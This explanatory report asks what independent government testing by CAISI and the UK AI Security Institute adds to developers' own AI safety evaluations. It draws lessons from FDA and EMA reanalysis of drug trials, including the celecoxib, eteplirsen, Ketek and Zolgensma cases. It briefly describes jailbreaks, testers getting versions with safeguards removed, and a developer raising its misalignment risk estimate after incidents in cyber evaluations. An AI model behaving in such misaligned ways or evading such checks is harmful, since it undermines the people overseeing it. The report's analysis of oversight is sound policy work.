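# What independent government testing can add to an AI developer's own safety evaluations

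## Who tests a new drug or AI model, and what does the government see?

The company that wants to sell a new drug runs the main safety tests on it. Similarly, the company that builds a new AI model designs the safety tests, runs them on its own computers and writes the public account of the results. In both industries, most of the evidence about a product comes from the company that gains from selling it.

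Governments check new drugs and some AI models in addition to the developers' own testing. In the United States, a company cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews applications for the European Union. Government checking of AI is newer and much more limited. The best-known testers are two public institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). They test some of the most capable models before release, if the companies agree.

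In drug regulation, the "sponsor" is the company that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval. The counterpart in AI is the developer, which builds a model and runs the primary safety tests on it. In both fields, a reviewer is a body independent of the company that checks the company's evidence or runs its own tests.

### From trial protocol to FDA decision

A drug's path to approval begins when its sponsor writes a protocol, the plan of a trial, which sets out who may enter, what dose they get, which outcome the doctors will measure and how the statisticians will analyse the numbers. Before the first volunteer in an American trial takes a new drug, the sponsor files the protocol with the FDA, together with laboratory and animal results, and waits 30 days while the agency decides whether to object. The trials usually come in three phases, beginning with a few dozen people and ending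 with hundreds or thousands, and they take years. Sponsors commonly meet FDA staff again before the last phase to check that they plan to measure the outcome the agency wants, because a mistake in a large trial is expensive.

If the results look good, the sponsor files a new drug application. It contains the sponsor's own analyses and patient-level data, meaning each patient's trial record rather than averages and summary tables. FDA staff can use these records to do a reanalysis, which is their own analysis of the data the sponsor collected.

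A page from an older FDA handbook, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes much of the review work as an attempt to confirm the sponsor's conclusion that the drug is safe and effective. A medical reviewer might check whether the drug works in a group of patients that the sponsor didn't analyse separately. Or the reviewer might disagree with the sponsor about which patients to include, and test the drug's effectiveness again with a revised list. If the result differs from the sponsor's, the medical reviewer will probably ask a statistical reviewer to reanalyse the data too. Pharmacologists also consult the statisticians when a long-term animal study suggests that a drug causes cancer.

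Meanwhile, FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials. They compare the figures in the application with the patients' original charts, which can reveal invented patients or unreported side effects. Other inspectors may visit the factory.

Each reviewer then writes an evaluation with a recommendation, and a division or office director weighs them and decides. The handbook lists three possible decisions: approval, "approvable" and "non-approvable". In 2008 the FDA merged the last two into a single "complete response letter", which explains what is wrong with the application. The usual review times come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which has sponsors pay for part of the review. The FDA aims to act on most standard applications within ten months, and within six for drugs that could markedly improve the treatment of a serious condition. For a drug with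 a new active ingredient, the review period starts only after a 60-day filing check, so the sponsor waits about twelve months, or eight for the faster review.

### From internal tests to release

An AI developer does not have to agree a test plan with any American or British agency. During and after training, its staff run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in software, and how it behaves. They also test its safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so it is more worrying than one that works for a single request.

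The developer publishes the results in a system card, usually on the day of release. System cards have grown long, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one Anthropic model, runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. Anthropic reported the strongest overall hacking and cyber-defence abilities of any model it had released, measured largely on its own suite of tests. Because of recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, it also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) leads to catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also tested the model, and Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. Anthropic did not play down the model's abilities or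 risks, but its staff chose the tests, ran nearly all the ones in the card and decided how to word the conclusion.

A government does pre-deployment testing once there is a model worth testing and before its release. The developer gives the government's testers access for some days or weeks, they report back, and the developer makes whatever changes it thinks right. The simplest form is black-box access, in which the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Some testers get more access than this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Such a version lets a tester measure what the model can do without first having to get past its refusals. To learn whether the refusals hold,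 the tester also needs the version that the public will get.

The developer then releases the model. Testing can continue, and the institutes do test models already on the market, but by then users have them too.

### Who tests for the government

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI in 2025 (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's website has a page under that name, and UK AISI was using it by 12 October 2026. The new name is part of a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). CAISI is still the clearer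 label because the agreements and most of the published assessments use it.

The agreements now cover five American developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated terms. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and staff from other agencies can take part. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that their developers had not yet released.

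All of this is voluntary, and CAISI's remit is narrower than the term "AI safety" might suggest. NIST says CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which a neutral examiner would not normally be asked to do. The FDA has no comparable duty to protect American drug companies from foreign rules.

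The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a broader range of subjects. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers two years of tests on cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and models' influence on people. The institute tests models before and after deployment and passes its findings to the developers so they can strengthen their safeguards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

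However capable UK AISI is, its access to new models can depend on developers' goodwill and on the US government's view of what they should share. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI would typically have tested such models first. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing a Politico story, reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the British until American officials had finished their own tests. Within three weeks the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

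### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of departments and agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, designates these models after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, the group also had to create a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

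The period of access is easy to misread. Developers may give the government up to 30 days, and the 30 days count back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still. Thirty is also a ceiling, so a review of one week would fit the text just as well. (How much a short deadline costs the reviewer is a question for evidence, and some exists.)

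Under the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A drug sponsor cannot sell its product without the FDA's approval, but an AI developer that ignores the framework can release its model immediately, unless the government uses another law to stop it.

The White House has not published the finished framework, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, those whose developers do not let the public download them, and that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. Testing a near-final version is more useful because a developer can change a model substantially in the last weeks before release. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.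 The NSA has a key role, though its deputy director did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the government sets narrow criteria or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order's wording may create another gap, because its threshold rests on cyber capabilities alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but had dangerous capabilities in biology might never become a covered frontier model, although CAISI's separate agreements could still cover such a model.

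### Three kinds of check

A reviewer can recheck the company's data, run new tests, or inspect the company's records and sites. Drug regulators and AI testers divide their effort among these three tasks very differently.

Rechecking is the core of FDA review, and patient-level data make it possible. AI testers have less to work with, because the CAISI agreements and the executive order both centre on access to the model, and a system card gives mostly the developer's summary of its tests. CAISS, a group at the Norwegian research institute Simula that is unrelated to the American CAISI, reviewed Anthropic's system card for two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks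 and proprietary methods. Anthropic later corrected the card, which had described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in place for the runs behind the published scores. The error looks minor, but readers of the card had little chance of catching it without the records of those runs.

CAISI and UK AISI mostly run new tests. The FDA does not normally repeat a sponsor's clinical trial, which would take years and need patients willing to enrol. A finished AI model can be tested again with computers and skilled staff, so a government can run tests that the developer never ran. For example, the company Scale AI built DualChem in partnership with CAISI, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale has kept the questions private so that models cannot have learned the answers in training, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark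 through CAISSI partnership* (2026). When Scale tested about 30 leading models, they answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use.

Unlike the other two checks, inspection can reveal a test that the company ran but left out of its report, or an incident that it never disclosed. FDA inspectors do this routinely, but government arrangements for AI include little that resembles it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. But an incident report contains only what the company noticed and chose to write down, while an inspector reads the logs directly.

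### What a second check is worth

The marginal value of a second check is the harm it prevents beyond what the first check would have prevented, minus its costs. A second check can prevent harm by finding a flaw only if the product has one that the company missed, played down or intended to leave in place. The reviewer must then find it, and the chance that a reviewer finds a flaw that is present is its detection probability. Someone must also act on the finding by fixing the product, restricting it or holding it back. A second check may also prevent harm without finding anything, if the company tests more carefully because it knows that someone will look.

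Government testing requires paying testers and delays useful products, and people can die waiting for a delayed drug. False alarms also do harm. The government must also keep sensitive information secret, and the Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding such details about AI models would be a tempting target for attackers.

A reviewer who is likely to detect any given flaw may still add little to the developer's own testing. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws, and the developer finds and fixes nine. A reviewer who could have found only those same nine adds nothing. A reviewer who could find only three of the ten would be far more useful if one of them is the flaw the developer missed.

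## What do regulators catch when they reanalyse a drug company's data?

Drug regulators have rechecked companies' trial results for decades. The FDA publishes many of its reviews, so outsiders can compare a company's account of a trial with the agency's. It is harder to tell how much of any difference came from reanalysing the data, because reviewers can also find problems by reading the company's own tables.

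### How a reanalysis works

A reviewer starts with the patient-level data, which include each patient's treatment and starting date, the dates of any important events, and when and why the patient left the trial. The reviewer first uses these data to recalculate the sponsor's main result. In a large trial of the painkiller celecoxib, for example, 11 patients on the drug had serious ulcer complications in the first six months. The celecoxib patients had spent a combined 1,441 years on treatment by then, so the rate was 0.76 per 100 patient-years. Patients on older painkillers had 20 complications in 1,384 years, a rate of 1.45. If the reviewer gets different numbers from the sponsor, one of them has made a mistake or they have counted different patients.

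The reviewer then compares the analysis with the protocol, which the sponsor wrote before it knew the results. Trials measure many things, and at the usual threshold two equally good drugs have a 5% chance of differing "significantly" on any one of them by luck. With ten unrelated measures, the chance of at least one such difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So a sponsor that picks its main outcome, time period or group of patients after seeing the results can easily present luck as a finding. A change to the protocol is much less suspicious if the sponsor made it before anyone knew which patients had received which drug.

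Missing data give the sponsor more choice in how to analyse a trial. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and 30 leave the drug group but only 10 leave the placebo group. Among those who stay, 42 of 70 improve on the drug (60%) and 45 of 90 on the placebo (50%), so the drug looks better. If the reviewer counts everyone who left as a failure, the figures become 42% and 45%, and the drug looks slightly worse. Nobody knows how the missing patients would have fared, so neither calculation can be called correct. But the trial is not strong evidence that the drug works, because a reasonable assumption about those patients reverses the result.

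Reviewers also look for signs of invented data, such as values that vary too little, values copied from one patient's record into another's, or one clinic reporting far better results than all the others. These patterns can have innocent explanations, so reviewers use them mainly to decide where to send inspectors.

### Celecoxib: six months or the whole trial

Ibuprofen and similar painkillers can cause stomach ulcers, some of which bleed dangerously. The company G.D. Searle developed celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, to avoid this. The older drugs block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Celecoxib mainly blocks COX-2, which is involved in pain and inflammation, and leaves COX-1 to protect the stomach lining. The FDA approved celecoxib for arthritis but kept the standard stomach warning on its label. Searle ran the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) to get the warning changed.

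Nearly 8,000 patients took at least one dose in the study. Half took celecoxib at two to four times the labelled arthritis doses, and the rest took ordinary doses of an older painkiller, either ibuprofen or diclofenac. The main outcome was ulcer complications, meaning bleeding, a hole in the stomach or gut wall, or a blocked stomach outlet.

*Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*, published by Silverstein, Faich and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in September 2000, reported results from six months of treatment. Ulcer complications were about half as common with celecoxib as with the comparison drugs, but the p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drugs were equal) was 0.09, above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Adding less serious ulcers that had caused symptoms gave rates of 2.08 per 100 patient-years with celecoxib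 and 3.54 with the comparison drugs, with a p-value of 0.02. Silverstein and colleagues concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers and complications combined.

The study had run for longer than six months. The Therapeutics Initiative (2001), a drug-assessment group at the University of British Columbia, read the FDA's files and pointed out that the study combined two trials, a 12-month comparison with diclofenac and a 15-month comparison with ibuprofen. According to the review article *Reporting bias in medical research*, the study's authors had the full results when they published and did not disclose this. The FDA also had the results for both periods, which Searle had included in its application in June 2000, three months before the JAMA article.

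*Medical Officer Review* (Witter, 2000), by the FDA's medical officer, compares the two periods. The table uses his counts of complications and years of treatment. The middle row is the whole trial minus the first six months.

| Period | Complications, celecoxib | Complications, older drugs | Rate per 100 patient-years, celecoxib | Rate per 100 patient-years, older drugs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
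| First six months | 11 | 20 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 0.092 |
| After six months | 6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.12 | |
| Whole trial | 17 | 21 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.450 |

Celecoxib's advantage shrank because patients on the older drugs almost stopped having complications after six months, while those on celecoxib kept having them at nearly the same rate as before. Only seven patients had complications in that later period, so the dispute over which period to use depended on very few people.

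G.D. Searle had a serious argument for preferring the six-month data. Patients prone to ulcers tend to drop out early, so the later data mostly compare patients who are less prone to them. In its *CLASS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2001), Searle added that stomach upsets had driven more high-risk patients out of the diclofenac group than out of the others, which made diclofenac look safer than it was.

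Witter tested this argument against the dropout records. If it were right, high-risk patients should have left the comparison groups more often than the celecoxib group. Among patients with two or more risk factors, 75% left the ibuprofen group and 65% left the diclofenac group, compared with 67% for celecoxib. Dropouts seemed important if he counted only moderate and severe stomach upsets, but much less so if he included mild ones. He concluded that dropouts did not adequately explain the results for diclofenac, though he thought that only a trial designed for the purpose could settle how much they matter.

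They disagreed in a similar way over aspirin, which causes ulcers itself and which about a fifth of the patients took. Among patients not taking aspirin, those on celecoxib had five complications at six months, against 14 in the comparison group (p = 0.037). Silverstein and colleagues described this analysis as prespecified, but Witter objected that it was "not a prospectively defined endpoint". The protocol had listed aspirin as a risk factor to examine, so both descriptions have some basis. Over the whole trial, the p-value for patients not taking aspirin rose to 0.185.

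Witter called celecoxib generally safe and noted that the trends in ulcer complications favoured it. But it had not beaten the older drugs on the trial's main outcome in either period, and it did not beat diclofenac on any ulcer measure. The Therapeutics Initiative made a harsher argument from the FDA's figures, in which serious adverse events of all kinds had affected 6.8% of celecoxib patients and 5.8% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Witter had seen that serious events were more numerous with celecoxib but found no pattern that pointed to a specific risk.

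Less of this was reanalysis than the case's reputation suggests. Witter's footnotes trace the key p-values, including the 0.450, to tables in Searle's own 24,295-page trial report, so Searle had calculated the unwelcome number itself and sent it to the FDA. Witter gave that number proper weight and checked Searle's reasons for setting it aside. He could do this only because the FDA had the complete results. A reviewer with only the JAMA article would have had just six months of data.

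In June 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the study but kept the stomach warning. Pharmacia and Pfizer, which by then sold the drug, announced that the label "reaffirms" the drug's safety profile.

### Eteplirsen: reading the muscle samples again

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres from damage. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young. Sarepta Therapeutics developed eteplirsen for boys with certain mutations in the dystrophin gene. The drug makes their cells skip a section of the gene's instructions called exon 51, so the cells can produce a shortened form of the protein. Sarepta sought accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant when a drug changes a laboratory measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For eteplirsen, that measurement was the amount of dystrophin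 in muscle.

The first evidence came from a trial in 12 boys. Researchers stained thin slices of muscle and counted the fibres that seemed to contain dystrophin. In 2013 they reported that after 48 weeks of treatment, the share of such fibres had risen to roughly half the normal level. But whether a faintly stained fibre counts is a matter of judgement, and someone who hopes the drug works may count more of them. After FDA staff raised doubts, independent pathologists read the images again without knowing which samples came from treated boys, and found a far smaller increase.

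Fibre counts also treat a fibre with a trace of dystrophin the same as one with plenty. A Western blot, the other method Sarepta used, measures the amount of protein. In a later trial it showed an average increase of 0.3% of the normal level, with individual boys ranging from zero to 1.3%, according to *Exondys Approval*, an article in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet. The drop from 50% to 0.3% doesn't measure how much the FDA corrected the effect, because the first figure counts fibres and the second measures protein. Some of the drop came from the blinded reading and some from a better test, and the later trial also had different patients.

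FDA staff were just as sceptical of a third measurement. Sarepta pointed out that a genetic test had confirmed exon skipping in every treated patient. FDA staff replied in their briefing document that the test can detect a few copies of a molecule and that even a trivial signal counts as positive. The result was evidence that the drug had some effect in the cells, but hardly showed that the effect was large enough to help patients.

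A purely statistical reanalysis would have missed the main problem, because the error was in the original fibre counts. Recalculating the averages from those counts would have reproduced the published result. To find the error, the reviewers needed the stored images, people to read them blind, and new laboratory measurements.

By 2016 FDA officials largely agreed on the amount of dystrophin but disagreed about whether it was enough for approval. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, thought boys would need about 10% of the normal level before the disease changed course. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, rejected that threshold and thought the increase in some patients was enough for accelerated approval. Unger appealed in a July 2016 memo, *Scientific Appeal*, but Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock. She approved the drug on 19 September over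 the objections of reviewers and senior staff, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. The FDA also required Sarepta to run another trial to show that the drug preserves movement, the news service RAPS reported.

According to Discover's *Eteplirsen*, Unger and Califf later wrote together to *Annals of Neurology*, which had published the 2013 result. Califf, the commissioner, had let the approval stand, but he agreed with Unger that the original paper was misleading.

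### Synchron and Panexcell: samples that could not be trusted

A company that wants to sell a generic drug doesn't normally have to repeat the original trials, but it must show that its version reaches the blood in the same way. A few dozen healthy volunteers take the brand-name drug and the generic on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood over the following hours. The generic passes if the ratio of its blood levels to the brand-name drug's, including the margin of error (a 90% confidence interval), lies between 80% and 125%. Generic companies often hire outside laboratories to run these tests, and a dishonest laboratory can produce a pass by swapping or diluting blood samples.

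Regulators can sometimes detect swapped blood samples by comparing volunteers' curves of drug concentration over time. Two people who take the same pill absorb and clear it at different speeds, so their curves should differ. If a laboratory puts one volunteer's blood in another's tubes, the two curves will nearly coincide. A computer can compare every pair of volunteers in a study, and then compare volunteers across studies by the same laboratory. No single sponsor could make the comparison across studies, because each sees only its own data.

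In September 2021 the FDA told drug companies that it would not accept studies from two Indian laboratories, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab, because of falsified data. Companies that had relied on them had to repeat the studies elsewhere. Was this a success for reanalysis? Partly, it seems. FDA staff had examined the submitted data and had also inspected the laboratories, and it matters which came first. If odd curves sent the inspectors to the door, reanalysis deserves much of the credit. If the inspectors found the problem and the statisticians then measured its extent, it deserves less. Without a firm answer, it's safest to count the case as joint work. (Inspectors have uncovered other frauds that the data alone did not reveal.)

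### How often does a second look change the answer?

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often regulators find problems, because people remember the reviews that found something. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin, Yasinskaya and colleagues, 2014) has the best figures on the FDA's decisions. It covers the 302 drugs with a new active ingredient that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, excluding diagnostic products and seven applications that companies withdrew before a decision. The FDA approved 151 of them, or half, on the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the rest, typically after a delay of more than a year.

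A failure rate of 50% sounds like strong evidence for a second check, and in one sense it is. These companies had finished their trials and thought their drugs were ready to sell. But the reasons for failure vary a lot in what they reveal about reanalysis:

| Problem in the first application | Drugs | Share of the 151 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the right dose | 24 | 15.9% |
| Main outcome did not capture a meaningful benefit | 20 | 13.2% |
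| Different outcomes gave inconsistent results | 20 | 13.2% |
| Weaker effect than existing treatment | 20 | 13.2% |
| Drug worked only in some trials, sites or groups of patients | 17 | 11.3% |
| Patients studied did not reflect likely users | 11 | 7.3% |

Sacks and colleagues took the reasons from the FDA's letters and internal reviews, and sorted them by type of problem rather than by how the reviewer found it. A reviewer can notice a badly chosen outcome or the wrong kind of patient from the trial's design, without opening a data file. The finding that seems most likely to have come from reanalysis is that 17 drugs worked only in some places or groups. If FDA staff found all 17 that way, they caught a problem through reanalysis in about one in 18 of all the applications. The share could be higher, because reanalysis may also have contributed to doubts about dose or safety.

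Not every rejection prevented harm. Almost half of the rejected drugs eventually reached the market, and for some of them the first rejection may have delayed patients' access to a useful medicine while the sponsor gathered more data. For others, the extra work may have led to a safer dose or a better label. The clearest benefits are probably among the 80 drugs that the FDA had not approved by the end of the study. For 11 of these, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, although some of those differences could have been due to chance. The researchers who judged the reasons for rejection, by consensus, worked at the FDA, so they had expert knowledge of the files but limited independence.

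*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, published in 2008 by former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues, shows a sharper contrast between companies' claims and the FDA's view. It compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, all registered with the agency by drug companies, with what appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and only three were published in line with the FDA's verdict. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

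Turner's comparison is excellent evidence that companies' public accounts can mislead, but weaker evidence about what the FDA added. The sponsors had given the agency the unfavourable trials, as the law required, so the FDA didn't have to discover them. Much of the gap between the journals and the FDA's reviews arose because the agency knew about every trial and judged each one by the outcome named in its protocol. The FDA's fuller picture also had little effect on which drugs reached patients, since it had approved all 12. The agency knew that the evidence was more mixed than it appeared in the journals, but few doctors read its reviews.

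People sometimes use the third study to argue for reanalysis in general, but it did not involve the FDA. In 2014 Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature for published reanalyses of randomised trials and found only 37. In 13 of them (35%), the reanalysis led to a different conclusion about which patients should be treated. In nine of the 13, the new conclusion was that doctors should treat more patients, so reanalysis does not always make a treatment look worse.

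The 35% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many trials would change their message under review. Researchers may choose to reanalyse trials they already doubt, or may want to demonstrate a new method. A reanalysis that agrees with the original is also harder to publish. Only five of the 37 reanalyses were done by entirely independent teams, and the rest included at least one author of the original trial. Estimating how likely a reviewer is to detect a flawed trial requires a known set of flawed trials and a count of how many the reviewer finds, and none of these three studies has both.

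### The EMA's experiment with patient-level data

Europe is a useful comparison because the EMA normally works from companies' study reports and summary tables, although it can request patient-level data. If reanalysis added a great deal, the EMA should make noticeably different decisions once it had that data.

In September 2022 the agency began a pilot to find out what patient-level data would add. Companies volunteered the data with their applications for new medicines or for changes to approved ones. Analysts used the files to check benefits and harms, study how the dose relates to the effect, and choose which trial sites to inspect. The agency planned to cover about ten applications in two to three years, and to compare analysis by national regulators, EMA staff and an outside contractor.

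By December 2023 the pilot had included five applications. The EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, includes a survey of participants. Of those surveyed, 83% saw added value in at least one aspect of assessment and decision-making, such as a better understanding of the application or fewer questions to the company, and 93% saw added value for planning inspections. Participants thought statistical analysis was most useful for complex applications and for medicines whose benefits and risks were finely balanced. They also said that Europe's regulators needed more people with skills in statistical programming and modelling.

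These percentages measure respondents' opinions, not whether the EMA approved a drug it would otherwise have refused, changed a dose or added a warning. An assessor could find the data helpful and still reach the same decision, perhaps sooner. Both the respondents and the companies had chosen to take part. A company that knew of an awkward pattern in its data would have had good reason not to volunteer, so the pilot may have left out the applications where reanalysis would matter most.

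Later reports cover more applications but do not give the number of changed decisions. By June 2025 the pilot included ten applications, eight of them for new marketing authorisations, according to Psarelli's (2025) slides, *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*. By December 2025 the agency had selected 13. The EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) report, published in January 2026, called the pilot "successful" and cited early evidence that such analysis could speed up the authorisation of new medicines. Faster review is a separate benefit from catching flaws. The EMA extended the pilot and planned a follow-up report for the last quarter of 2026. Under a proposed reform of EU law, companies would routinely send the data with new applications, though Psarelli did not expect it to take effect before 2028.

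A regulator with more data is not necessarily stricter. The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016, but the EMA refused to authorise it in 2018. By then the EMA could read the FDA reviewers' published objections, so it could use the FDA's reanalysis without repeating it.

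## What does reanalysis of drug trials miss?

The FDA's medical officer could test Searle's explanation for the celecoxib results because he had the dropout records and no reason to doubt them. If a clinic invents its results or a meter gives wrong readings, a reviewer can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Some honestly run trials also never collect the data needed to answer the reviewer's question.

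### Telithromycin: false records from a clinic

Telithromycin, sold as Ketek, is an antibiotic for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis. Aventis applied to sell it in the United States in 2000. Two patients had suffered serious liver problems that the drug might have caused, so the FDA asked for a much larger safety trial. Aventis then ran Study 3014, which compared telithromycin with an older antibiotic. The study enrolled more than 24,000 patients at 1,824 sites in less than four months, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2006), which investigated the drug's approval.

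Anne Kirkman-Campbell enrolled 407 patients, more than any other doctor, although the protocol recommended between 4 and 50 at each site. FDA inspectors visited her clinic in the autumn of 2002 and found that many of her patients had come for help with their weight, not for a respiratory infection. The inspectors referred the case to the agency's criminal investigators. She later pleaded guilty and received a 57-month sentence, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2006), in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*.

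A reviewer could apparently have seen many of the warning signs in the Ketek study without visiting the clinic. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), a hearing transcript, the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, gives a long list of them. The clinic had reported no side effects in its first 300 patients, and every patient had supposedly taken the medicine exactly as instructed. Many patients had joined the study in a short time while the office was closed for lunch. A reviewer with patient-level data and enrolment times could have noticed all of this, but other signs, such as forged signatures on consent forms and diagnoses in ink of a different colour, existed only on paper in the clinic.

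FDA staff noticed how many patients Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled and how fast, which helps explain why they asked for an inspection. But a large, well-organised clinic might also enrol people quickly, so someone had to read the patients' charts to find out why enrolment was so fast.

People working for Aventis had seen the problems months earlier. Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored the study for a contractor called PPD, visited the clinic in February 2002. She was worried enough to call the ethics board responsible for the patients, but none of the three organizations (the board, PPD and Aventis) warned the FDA. Cisneros believed that Aventis already knew of the fraud, because its own auditor had visited a few weeks before her. The company said that Aventis learned of the fraud only after submitting the study (Outsourcing-Pharma, *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'*, 2007). The FDA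 did not accept this, and in October 2007 it sent the company a warning letter accusing it of knowingly submitting unreliable data (Barnes, *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud*, 2007).

The FDA approved telithromycin in April 2004. Its officials later said they had not relied on Study 3014 and had searched it only for findings that counted against the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. But a clinic that hides side effects is unlikely to supply such findings. The agency also looked at reports of side effects from countries where telithromycin was already on sale. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, objected that those reports could not have revealed rare liver failure, so its absence from them meant little, according to The Pump Handle (2006), a public-health blog. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that seven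 months after approval, a patient with a mild respiratory infection took the drug and died of liver failure, and that more cases followed.

The designers of Study 3014 aimed for a 95% chance of detecting harms that affect at least one patient in 4,000. If severe liver injury was much rarer than that, the study would probably have missed it even without the fraud.

### Zolgensma: dates of death on a mouse cage

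Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that kills many babies before the age of two. Its maker, AveXis, belonged to the Swiss drug company Novartis. For part of the therapy's development, AveXis tested the strength of each batch on mice with a mutation that kills them about 15 days after birth without treatment. Staff wrote each mouse's date of death on its cage card, copied the date onto a data sheet, calculated how long the typical mouse had survived and compared the result with that for a reference batch.

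On 14 March 2019 an employee alleged that two senior executives had altered some of these data, mainly dates of death, or told others to alter them. AveXis's investigators spent more than 2,000 hours comparing the cage cards with the data sheets and hundreds of spreadsheets, according to the company's reply to FDA inspectors (AveXis, 2019). Some mismatches had innocent explanations. In a related investigation, for example, staff had not known whether to count the day of birth as a day of survival. AveXis dismissed the two executives, who denied wrongdoing.

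The FDA approved Zolgensma on 24 May without knowing any of this. AveXis told the agency on 28 June, 106 days after the allegation. The FDA explained in its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy* that the false data were a small part of the application and did not change its view of the trials in children. When AveXis recalculated the results, every batch that had passed the test still passed. According to Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, an FDA official thought the agency would still have approved the therapy, but at a later date.

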